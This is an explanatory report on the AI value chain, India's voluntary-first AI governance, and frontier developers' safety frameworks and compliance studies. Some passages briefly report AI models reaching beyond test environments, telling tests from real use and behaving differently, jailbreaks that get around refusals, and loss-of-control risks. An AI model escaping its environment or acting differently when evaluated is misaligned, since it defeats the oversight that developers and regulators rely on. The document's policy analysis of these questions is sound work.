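# Voluntary AI safety frameworks and the AI value chain as a basis for proportionate regulation

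## What is the AI value chain, and how could it guide regulation?

The AI value chain is the set of actors and steps involved in building an AI model, adapting it and using it in ways that affect people. One company trains the model. Others rent it out, build products on it, or buy those products to diagnose patients, screen job applicants or approve loans. A government that wants to regulate AI has to decide which of these actors should have which duties, and how heavy those duties should be.

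Some of the companies already have their own safety frameworks, which are published policies for finding, measuring and limiting severe risks from their frontier models. Frontier models are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. India's government has proposed, more explicitly than others, to let voluntary measures reduce risk first, learn how the value chain works, and then place duties where they fit. The aim is proportionate regulation, in which the burden on each actor matches the risk it creates or can reduce.

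### Six roles in one loan decision

For example, a bank might use an AI assistant to assess loan applications. The developer is the AI company that trained the underlying frontier model. The cloud host is the cloud provider that runs the model in its data centres and rents out access. The integrator is the software firm that rents this access and builds the assistant, which reads an applicant's documents, summarises the finances and suggests a decision. The bank is the deployer because it uses the assistant under its own authority. The loan officer who types the requests is the user, and the applicant is the affected person, who bears the result but had no part in producing it.

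One organisation can fill several of these roles. In *Reconciling the AI Value Chain with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, Engler and Renda (2022) sorted value chains into seven types. The simplest involves a single company, such as a warehouse operator that writes, trains and runs its own system for assigning tasks to staff. *A typology of the machine learning value chain*, a shorter Brookings account of the same typology, describes the other extreme, exam-proctoring software that combines separate models for video, audio and typing, possibly from three different developers.

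No one in the loan example sees the whole value chain. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe how knowledge declines in both directions along it. The developer knows the model's limits and its known failure modes, but not what people will use it for. The firms in the middle adapt the model to the setting where harm occurs, yet they are often smaller and less technically capable. The bank understands its own lending best, but may not know about a weakness that the developer found a year ago. The cloud host knows who its customers are and can cut them off, but has little reason to know that one of them is turning down loans. The loan officer can in principle overrule a suggestion, but Reed and colleagues see a clear risk that people in this position will stop judging for themselves and simply accept what the system suggests. The applicant knows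 more than anyone about their own finances but has no control over any part of the chain.

What an integrator can learn about a model and do with it depends on how it gets access. Many integrators rent access through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another and receive answers. As Brookings explains, such a client can only enter inputs and read outputs, so it has to trust the developer's documentation, while the developer has little insight into what the client does with the answers. An integrator that has the model itself can test it far more thoroughly and can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, more specific set of data. The two arrangements have become less distinct because some developers now let clients fine-tune through an API.

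Suppose the assistant rejects people with seasonal incomes more often than it should. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a bank may not know about a fault like this. The developer's tests may have shown that the model misreads irregular payslips, but the developer may have kept the results confidential for commercial reasons. The integrator may have caused the fault without noticing, for example by trimming long documents to save money and losing the page that explains the gaps in income. Or the fault may arise only from the combination of a model that treats missing months cautiously and a bank that sets a strict cut-off.

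### The trouble with the word "deployer"

Writing on this subject uses inconsistent terms. Article 3 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, defines a deployer as an organisation or person that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for private use. The bank is therefore a deployer. In the European Commission's 2021 draft, it would have been a "user", a term that Engler and Renda found confusing. They noted that others had suggested "deployer" instead.

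Reed and colleagues call the software firm the "deployer" and the bank the "user" because they want a separate word for firms between the two ends of the chain. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) use "deployer" in their simplest case for a firm that fine-tunes a model and then puts it to work, which could be either company. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, define the term more broadly, drawing on US and Australian government standards. Their definition covers both firms that build AI into products and organisations that use it in-house, so it includes the software firm and the bank. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, found that one incident database lists both Meta and the hackers who exploited one of its AI systems as deployers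 of that system.

| In the loan example | Term from here on | EU AI Act | Reed and colleagues | Saeri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | developer | provider of a general-purpose model | developer | general-purpose AI developer |
| Software firm | integrator | provider of an AI system | deployer | deployer |
| Bank | deployer | deployer | user | deployer |
| Loan officer | user | works for the deployer | works for the user | user |
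| Applicant | affected person | affected person | recipient | affected stakeholder |

A rule that "deployers must test for bias" would bind the bank under the EU Act's definition of "deployer", but the bank's supplier under Reed and colleagues' definition.

### Why the chain got longer

Banks used statistical models for lending long before chatbots, and the value chain behind those models was short. A task-specific system is built for one job. The builder takes records of past loans, including whether each borrower repaid, and trains a model to predict whether new applicants will repay. The builder and the bank often work together. As Wang and colleagues point out, both therefore know what the system is for and can foresee most of the ways it could hurt someone. If the bank wants a model for a different job, somebody usually has to build it from scratch.

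A general-purpose model is built without a specific task in mind. A language model, for example, is first trained to fill in missing words across an enormous body of text, and the resulting abilities can be used for children's stories, legal drafts and credit files. Another firm can fine-tune the model without knowing how the developer built it, and the developer may not know that the firm exists. Work that two companies used to do together is now divided among data suppliers, compute providers, model developers, hosting services, firms that adapt models and firms that build applications on them.

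Wang and colleagues argue that having many contributors is harder to manage in AI than in car making, because the later steps change the model itself. A car maker has thousands of suppliers, but an investigator can still take out the brake pad and inspect it. Once a firm has fine-tuned a model and built it into an application, nobody can cleanly divide the result into the developer's share and the integrator's. Wang and colleagues still don't excuse developers, because developers control core components and what they release, and because there are so few of them that they have great power over everyone downstream.

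In the 2021 draft of the EU Act, lawmakers assumed that each system passed directly from one provider to its users. Engler and Renda tested that assumption against their seven types and found odd results. For example, if a contractor built a custom fraud-detection system for a bank, the contractor would not count as a provider, since it never put a product on the market under its own name. The bank would carry the provider's duties for a system it had not developed and might not fully understand. The Act now has three main roles, which *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) lists as the provider of a general-purpose model, the provider of a system and the deployer.

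Three categories may not be enough for long. Reed and colleagues note that an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal through steps it chooses itself, can use outside tools and other AI systems while it works. Part of the value chain then forms only when the system runs, so a map drawn beforehand will not show it. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) sensibly recommends that lawmakers revise or drop legal categories that no longer match real differences in control and responsibility.

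### India's three claims

On 5 November 2025 India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) released the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, the work of a committee under Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at IIT Madras. The committee put adoption and growth first. It saw no need for a separate AI law at that stage and wanted existing regulators, such as the Reserve Bank of India for lenders, to govern the uses of AI in their own sectors. Its case for voluntary measures and for studying the value chain comes down to three claims:

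1. Voluntary measures can reduce emerging risks, and some may become mandatory as the industry matures.
2. Regulators do not fully understand the value chain.
3. More transparency about the chain would let them design rules that are targeted and proportionate.

The committee's definition of voluntary measures covers the safety frameworks of a few frontier developers, but also industry codes, technical standards and self-certification, which a bank or a software firm could adopt too. The committee favours such measures partly because heavy rules might stunt a young industry, and partly because firms that try out safeguards learn which ones work. It wants firms to record what they learn in a form that regulators and ordinary users can follow, so that the evidence can later support binding rules. It suggests encouraging firms to take part with rewards such as public certification, technical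 help and access to regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test products under relaxed rules. The approach depends on firms adopting the measures and publishing what they find, including results that reflect badly on them.

The guidelines themselves support the admission about regulators. India's main statute for digital platforms dates from 2000, and its broad category of "intermediary" includes telecom companies, search engines and cyber cafes. The committee could not say how that category applies to a system that generates its own content, and asked for amendments. The guidelines' 28-entry glossary does not include "developer", "deployer", "user" or "value chain".

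Outside India, Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 AI incidents to the filings that companies must make with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Half of the incidents were of a kind that the company had never disclosed as a risk, before or after, and the companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of them. These filings exist to inform investors, so they are a poor measure of what a banking supervisor could find out by asking. Still, a regulator who relied on what companies choose to disclose publicly would miss most incidents.

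A regulator has to know at least enough about the AI value chain to notice when contracts are failing to carry legal duties to the firm that could act on them. A government could ignore the chain, place every duty on the last organisation in it and let that organisation pass duties back by contract. In an example Brookings gives of this option, a company that uses a contractor's model to judge creditworthiness demands a guarantee that the model meets the law. This is cheap for the regulator and might work well between firms of similar size, but it looks much weaker when a mid-sized bank or a small software firm has to bargain with one of a handful of frontier developers. Brookings also points to a gap in American employment law, where the federal anti-discrimination agency can investigate an employer that uses a model in hiring but not the vendor that sold it, although the vendor may be the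 main source of the bias.

### What "proportionate" means here

The *India AI Governance Guidelines* call for proportionate regulation, with burdens that rise with the risk of the use and fit each actor's function in the value chain. A low-risk application may need only a transparency report and a way to complain, while finance and health may need additional safeguards. Regulators should also pick the least burdensome instrument that achieves the purpose, which might be a technical standard or an advisory rather than a binding rule. Under these principles, a chatbot that gives out the bank's opening hours would face very few requirements, even if it ran on the same frontier model as the loan assistant.

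In the loan chain, some duties are easy to assign. The company closest to the person almost always controls the setting in which the AI appears, so the bank should tell applicants about the AI. Other duties are harder to assign, such as a legal requirement to use good training data. If one firm trained the model and another then fine-tuned it, it's unclear whose data the requirement covers.

The two parts of the definition can also point to different actors, because the actor that creates a risk may not be the one best able to reduce it, and the people it harms may neither create it nor be able to reduce it. In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks over three rounds, in which the experts saw one another's reasons and could revise their answers. The panel judged users and affected people the most vulnerable, and assigned the most responsibility to developers of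 general-purpose models and to governance bodies such as governments, regulators and standards organisations. These are expert opinions, and they don't settle what developers should be required to do. Wang and colleagues think rules for the model itself usually end up shallow, because a model with many uses gives regulators little to base rules on except its size and the computing power used to train it. They would apply most rules to uses and consequences, and keep technical thresholds for severe risks that such rules can't practically address. India's committee also leans towards this approach.

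### From guidelines towards a law

The government has acknowledged weaknesses in its plan. PIB's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a summary issued in February by the government's Press Information Bureau, says that voluntary frameworks "lack legal enforceability" and that it is not clear enough how liability should be divided among developers, deployers and end-users. To address the second problem, the committee proposed graded liability based on an actor's function, the level of risk and the care the actor took, but it left the details to later work.

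The committee's action plan treated new laws as a long-term measure, but the government has since begun to consider them sooner. By April 2026, a new government body, the AI Governance and Economic Group, was preparing to argue for a single legal framework for AI companies, according to *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026). On 8 October, the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper on regulation within a month, though he still expected industry to take primary responsibility for the risks, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). Two weeks later, he said that the risks of AI now warrant a law. Only the previous December, the government had told the upper house of parliament that it did not need a law spanning all sectors at that stage, as EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming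 Weeks* (2026) points out. The consultation paper is now late, and the ministry attributes the delay to recent developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (6 December 2026).

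## What do the leading firms' safety frameworks commit them to?

The most detailed voluntary measures so far are the safety frameworks of frontier developers. In a typical framework, the developer names a few ways its models could contribute to mass harm, describes how capable a model would have to be to make each one realistic, and promises stronger safeguards once a model reaches that level. Most developers also promise to hold a model back if the safeguards aren't ready.

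In these documents, "deployment" means a developer's release of a model to customers or the public. The bank in the loan example is a deployer too, but the frameworks cover the AI company's conduct, not the bank's.

### From a promise to test to a promise to stop

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, thought it notable that the commitments explicitly targeted frontier models. Under the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), any commitment that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than those already on the market, so GPT-4 and Claude 2 were exempt.

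The companies promised red-teaming, in which people inside and outside the firm attack a model to find dangerous behaviour, and the areas to cover included biological and cyber risks. They also promised to invest in security and to report publicly on what their models could and couldn't do, as Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* sets out. But none of the commitments specified what a company should do if its red team found something alarming. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* also noted that some commitments called for third-party oversight without specifying who would do the auditing. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation on much the same issues replaced them, so the idea of using voluntary measures until laws are in place predates India's guidelines.

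In 2023, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed policies that connect test results to decisions, and Anthropic adopted the first one that September. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the original as a public promise not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe until the company's safeguards kept the risk acceptably low.

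In May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write such policies by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit. Four more have joined since, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The Seoul signatories went well beyond the promises of 2023:

- **Thresholds.** Each company would define the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless the company adequately reduces it, and would explain how it monitors whether a model is getting close.
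- **Processes.** Each would set out in advance what it will do if a model reaches a threshold, and would assign people and resources to the job.
- **Not deploying.** In the extreme case, a company would not develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risk below the threshold.

The Seoul commitments let each company set its own thresholds. A signatory could therefore comply and still choose thresholds so high that no model would reach them for years.

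METR had counted 12 published frameworks by December 2025. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish one and comply with it, but the companies still write the contents.

### How a framework works, step by step

A developer starts by naming a risk and describing it in a threat model, a plausible path from something a model can do to a catastrophe. METR found three that most frameworks share: helping someone build a biological weapon, automating cyberattacks, and automating AI research itself. Beyond these, the lists differ a lot. Google DeepMind also covers harmful manipulation and misalignment, where a model pursues aims that its developer didn't intend. Meta covers only cyber, chemical and biological risks. Cohere, a Canadian firm that sells models to businesses, lists more ordinary harms, such as insecure code and outputs that lead to illegal discrimination.

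OpenAI's framework sets two capability thresholds. A model reaches "High" when it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and "Critical" when it opens up an unprecedented route to such harm. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing a High model and while still developing a Critical one. Microsoft sorts models into four levels using qualitative descriptions, while xAI and the coding start-up Magic rely more heavily on benchmark scores. Outsiders can check scores more easily than descriptions, but scores may be a poor guide to what an attacker could achieve. METR found no capability thresholds in the frameworks of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia.

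Only seven of the 12 frameworks include a commitment on elicitation, which means trying to draw out the most a model can do. Testers might give the model tools or use a version without the usual refusals, because a determined user may find a way around a refusal to discuss pathogens, for example. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, Anthropic measured how much access to the model helped novices, how well the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and how it scored on a public set of biology questions. xAI and Magic set thresholds without a commitment on elicitation, which is worrying because a company can stay below any threshold by testing half-heartedly. Nine frameworks cover when to test, usually during training, before release and again afterwards.

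**Apply safeguards.** One set of safeguards protects the released model from misuse, and all 12 frameworks include measures of this kind. They can include training the model to refuse harmful requests, restricting who gets access, and running classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had blocked attempts to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons (ABC News, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI*, 2026).

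The other set protects the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. A thief who copies the weights can run the model on other computers without the developer's filters, so the first set of safeguards depends on the second. Every framework except Naver's covers weight security, and METR notes that developers plan to guard against more sophisticated thieves as their models become more dangerous.

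**The firms commit to deciding who may approve a release.** At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the threat models and makes recommendations, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of its directors and has no financial stake in the company. According to Anthropic, the trust has been able since April 2026 to request an external review of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. Neither power lets the trust veto a release.

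Nine frameworks set conditions for halting a model's release if the safeguards fall short, and eight do so for halting development. By METR's tally, only six have both (those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft), and Cohere's has neither. A company that halts only the release still has a dangerous model on its servers, where someone could steal it or staff could misuse it. METR's tally predates February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its unilateral commitment to pause.

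### One threshold in three texts

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have superficially similar thresholds for a model's help with biological weapons. The table paraphrases wording that METR compiled in December 2025. Each row gives the lowest level at which that developer would require stronger safeguards.

| Framework | Whom the model helps | What it helps them do | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
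| Anthropic, version 2.2 | people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and use it | no stated baseline |
| OpenAI, version 2 | novices with a basic relevant background | create a known biological or chemical threat | the tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | actors with low to medium resources | cause additional harm on a severe scale with any of the four kinds of weapon | a world without generative AI |

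Suppose a model helps a chemistry student make a known toxin that could kill a handful of people. The model may well have reached OpenAI's threshold, which is about creating the threat, but it may not have reached Google DeepMind's, which depends on how much extra harm to expect. Helping the student build a radiological device instead would fall outside OpenAI's biological and chemical category.

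The baseline in the last column could determine whether a model crosses the threshold. If a company compared each new model with the best one already on the market, every release would add only a little, and the threshold might never be crossed even after many releases. OpenAI avoids this by using a 2021 baseline, and Google DeepMind by excluding generative AI from its baseline.

The three also share a weakness. They depend on the words "significantly", "meaningful" and "severe", and the company decides what those words mean. Two honest teams could look at the same trial, in which novices with the model did somewhat better than novices without it, and disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold.

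OpenAI and Anthropic added a higher level. OpenAI's Critical level covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that, once connected to laboratory equipment, can make a biological threat from start to finish without human help. Anthropic's covered models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, replaces the version in the table. Its main parts are recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of the company's safety goals, and regular risk reports with provisions for external review. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists a revised threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons among the updates to the policy.

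The new policy seems to rest less on a fixed threshold and more on a written argument. In the August report, Anthropic defends a series of numbered claims, such as that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and then lists ways it might be wrong. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which is hardly an independent check because Claude is Anthropic's own model. An argument can take in evidence that a fixed threshold would miss, but outsiders will find it harder to say that a company has broken an argument than that it has crossed a threshold.

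### How a framework could reduce risk

A developer that tests a model for bioweapon skills during training may find them months before any customer could. This works only if the developer has thought of the right risks and the tests bring out what the model can do. Models can sometimes tell a test from real use and behave differently. Anthropic admits in its August report that this may be more common than it believes.

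A company can also use a framework to make a hard decision before money depends on it. Once a model is finished and a rival is about to release its own, people who want to release the model will tend to find ambiguous test results reassuring. If the company published a stopping rule a year earlier, it can't ignore the rule without publicly breaking its word.

All 12 frameworks allow the company to revise its commitments, and Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Some of those changes strengthened oversight, so frequent revision isn't in itself a sign of bad faith. Still, a commitment is much weaker if the company can rewrite it when it becomes burdensome.

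A firm that stops alone may lose its customers to a less careful competitor. OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and Anthropic's has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Companies do sometimes hold back under pressure. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns in late September. That report alone does not show that the halt was due to a threshold in the framework rather than ordinary caution or fear of bad publicity.

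Shared practice is another possible benefit. Shortly after the 2023 commitments, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for working on safety together. Anthropic wanted its own policy to be "exportable", and other companies later published similar ones. If one firm works out a good way to measure how much a model helps novices, the others can build on it. For this to reduce risk, though, companies have to share their failures and measure comparable things. The three bioweapon thresholds aren't comparable yet, so a regulator who hears that two companies' models are both "below the threshold" can't conclude that they are equally safe. Weaker rules can also spread, because a company that loosens its framework gives its rivals an excuse to do the same.

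Publishing the text also gives outsiders something to check. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic set itself a deadline of 1 January 2027 to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met the goal on 6 October. Anyone can check that claim against the original wording and date, although Anthropic itself compared the method with the bug bounty and judged the result.

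This kind of accountability needs precise promises, a way for outsiders to learn what happened inside the company, and somebody who can impose consequences for a broken promise. Information from inside the company is often the hardest of these to get. In August 2026, the public learned from Anthropic's own risk report that the company's bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). Staff can also be a source of information, and Anthropic publishes a policy alongside its framework on reporting noncompliance and protecting those who report it (Anthropic, 2026).

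### The accord of September 2026

The newest commitments are largely about checking, with little on thresholds. On 29 September 2026, after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents in which their models reached beyond test environments, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. The company signatories were Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

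*‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) summarises reports that Zuckerberg drafted the accord. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, were at the lunch where the executives agreed the accord, but neither company signed. Both companies had made the 2023 commitments and have published frameworks.

Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out the four layers of control and audit that each company promised:

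1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also ensure that models don't hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
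4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord is under 400 words long, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). It contains no capability thresholds and no condition under which a company must hold back a model. An auditor assesses whether a company's controls operate as intended, but the company decides what they are intended to do, so a firm with weak controls could pass if they work as designed.

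The accord goes further than many frameworks on outside scrutiny. METR described the early frameworks as saying that companies intended to explore oversight by third parties or boards. The six companies have now promised both, and in December they agreed on dates with the White House's AI task force. By 31 December 2026, each is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold the first board-level reviews by the same date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

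Trump called the accord "morally binding". In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball found no mechanism to enforce it. In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse calls the December deadlines binding but says nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. Stan describes them as voluntary, which seems more accurate.

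Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord balances room for innovation with regulation. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, was sceptical of putting so much faith in self-policing when the consequences of hacking incidents will grow as models improve. Rugaber and colleagues pointed out that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps or had promised them before. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start". The signatories accepted that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time, which is close to the sequence India's committee proposed.

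The Dumfries House Principles are broader and much less specific. They grew out of a meeting between King Charles and AI leaders at Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts policy discussions, ran the talks that followed and published the ten principles on 4 December. People from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon contributed. The principles call for AI that serves people and the environment, prudence at the frontier, human accountability, and a fair sharing of benefits and burdens. Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) states that they don't aim to prescribe a regulatory system. John Lazar, the president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed them but said that engineers would have to put them into practice by making clear who is accountable at each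 stage of a system's life.

### Who the promises leave out

The frameworks and the accord largely lack that clarity because nearly all their promises are about developers. The accord applies to companies "training and deploying" frontier models. Only companies that build models signed it, although "deploying" could be read to include a bank that uses an AI assistant.

Many developers are also missing from METR's list of 12 frameworks, which includes no Chinese companies and few smaller developers. Open-weight models are a separate problem because, once the weights are published, anyone can remove the model's refusals and run it without classifiers, and protecting the weights from theft no longer serves a purpose. For these models, a framework is therefore mostly useful before release.

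Integrators can undo a developer's safety work without meaning to. The developer tests the model it releases, but an integrator such as a software firm may then fine-tune it, connect it to new tools or remove instructions that seemed unnecessary. Tests after release might catch some of the resulting problems, but only where the developer can see what its customers are doing. The frameworks do not require the integrator to test the changed model or report what it finds.

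Some cloud hosts have safety frameworks of their own. Amazon's threshold applies to Amazon's frontier models. For the models from other developers that Amazon rents out through its cloud, the relevant commitments are those developers' own, if they have made any.

The frameworks mention users mainly as people to screen and block, and affected persons almost only as potential victims of a catastrophe. If the loan assistant wrongly turned down applicants with seasonal incomes, most of the frameworks would not require anyone to look for the fault, because it would not involve pathogens, cyberattacks or runaway AI research. Of the 12 developers, only Cohere and Nvidia list unlawful discrimination among the risks they cover.

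## Do firms keep their commitments, and does risk fall?

A safety framework can fail to reduce risk because the company promises too little, breaks its promises, or keeps them without making harm much less likely. Researchers have looked closely at what companies promise and somewhat less closely at what they do. There is hardly any evidence on whether the frameworks make harm less likely, which is what a government that relies on voluntary measures most needs to know.

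### How much the frameworks promise

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has done the most thorough scoring of the texts. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the 12 published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Each criterion is a practice that a framework should commit the company to, such as stating the maximum risk it will accept. For biological weapons, that maximum could be a number of deaths. A framework gets 0% on a criterion if it doesn't mention the practice and 100% if its treatment is exemplary. Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two more reviewed all 780 scores for consistency.

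The scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The benchmark is an aspiration taken from industries that have managed deadly risks for decades, so the scores look worse than they are, and it's fairer to compare the companies with one another. A company that copied the best provision any of the 12 had written for each criterion would score 54%, so a typical company could triple its score by using provisions that already exist.

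Nearly all the frameworks share some gaps. Nine of the 12 scored 0% on committing to look for risks that nobody has identified yet, and the other three scored at most 10%. OpenAI's first framework had a dedicated workstream for this, but the later one doesn't. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk is too much in terms an outsider could verify. The median score for measures against loss of control, where a model escapes human oversight, was 6%, mainly because companies describe research they hope to do. None of the 12 includes a promise to let outside evaluators report without interference.

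Stelling and colleagues suggest that these gaps have different causes. Banks have long had risk officers, board risk committees and internal auditors, so AI companies that lack them probably just haven't adopted them. But nobody has a well-tested method for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe. If this explanation is right, a regulator could reasonably require an audit function now, while requiring a numerical risk limit might mostly produce invented numbers.

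The study has limits of its own. The criteria cover whether a company describes a process, not whether the process is good. The Anthropic score is for version 2.2, which the company has since replaced. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The main caveat is that the study scores documents rather than practice, so a careful company with a thin document would score badly and one that ignored its own excellent document would score well. Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders can't tell these cases apart without independent audits.

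### How the promises change

A company can also avoid breaking a commitment by rewriting it. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) tracks individual commitments through 12 revisions of seven developers' frameworks. Of the existing commitments that changed in substance, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document or a non-binding section. Companies gave some explanation for eight of the revisions. On a strict reading, these explanations omitted 64% of the changes in those revisions. On a lenient reading, which counts a change as identified if the company mentioned the general kind of commitment involved, they omitted 30%. Companies left out 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings on the strict reading.

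One of Google DeepMind's thresholds covers models that speed up AI research. It used to give doubling the 2020–2024 pace as an example of substantial acceleration. The newer version refers only to "historical rates", which is much harder to check, yet the company's announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened".

The 75% figure leaves out 173 new commitments. Counting them lowers the share of weakenings to a little under half of all changes. Claude models did much of the classifying under Zhu's direction, and no other person classified the changes independently. When different Claude models reclassified a sample, the share of weakenings was similar, but their classifications often differed from Zhu's on whether a company had fully or only partly announced a change. The finding that most changes to existing promises weaken them therefore looks fairly solid, while the exact share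 of unannounced changes is less certain. Zhu doesn't infer that anyone meant to hide anything. A company may have a good reason to weaken a commitment, such as discovering that the original was badly designed.

The best-known weakening came in February 2026, when Anthropic released version 3.0 of its policy without the earlier promise to pause regardless of what its competitors did. Gallagher sets out the company's reasons in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the watchdog The Midas Project. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under that pressure. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that it couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors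 were "blazing ahead".

Karnofsky makes the serious point that if a rule is so burdensome that staff badly want to find it doesn't apply, their wish can distort the measurements the rule depends on. But this is true of any voluntary rule that would seriously burden a firm, so the argument also supports a rule that binds competitors too. Gallagher similarly concludes that the policy failed because it applied only to Anthropic.

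Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with explaining the change at length in public, unlike xAI and Google DeepMind when they weakened their own frameworks. But Zhu counted 86 substantive changes in the same revision and found that Anthropic's account didn't fully identify 58 of them. Anthropic never mentioned, for example, that it had removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

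### Whether companies did what they promised

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies that had signed the 2023 White House commitments by July 2024. It divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company got a point for each indicator that its own publications, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met. Two scorers working separately agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 judgments, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

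Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, with an average of 17% and 11 companies at zero. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but that doesn't match its scores for individual companies.) However, companies have good reasons not to publish details of their defences, and some of the 11 hardly develop models at all. Wang, Huang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify which layer of the value chain they apply to. Companies scored highest on marking AI-generated audio and images so that people can trace them, but the 92% average is partly inflated because companies that make no such models automatically got full marks.

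Actual compliance may be higher than 53%, because a zero in this study means that the scorers found no public evidence, and the companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments. But the scorers also gave credit for a single constructive step. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

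Members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety body, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for non-members. The forum may have helped its members comply, but it's at least as likely that the companies that joined were already doing these things.

The easiest of the 2024 Seoul commitments to check is the promise to publish a safety framework, because anyone can see whether a company has done so. Of the 20 signatories, 12 (60%) have published one. Stelling and colleagues name six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Their list doesn't account for the other two.

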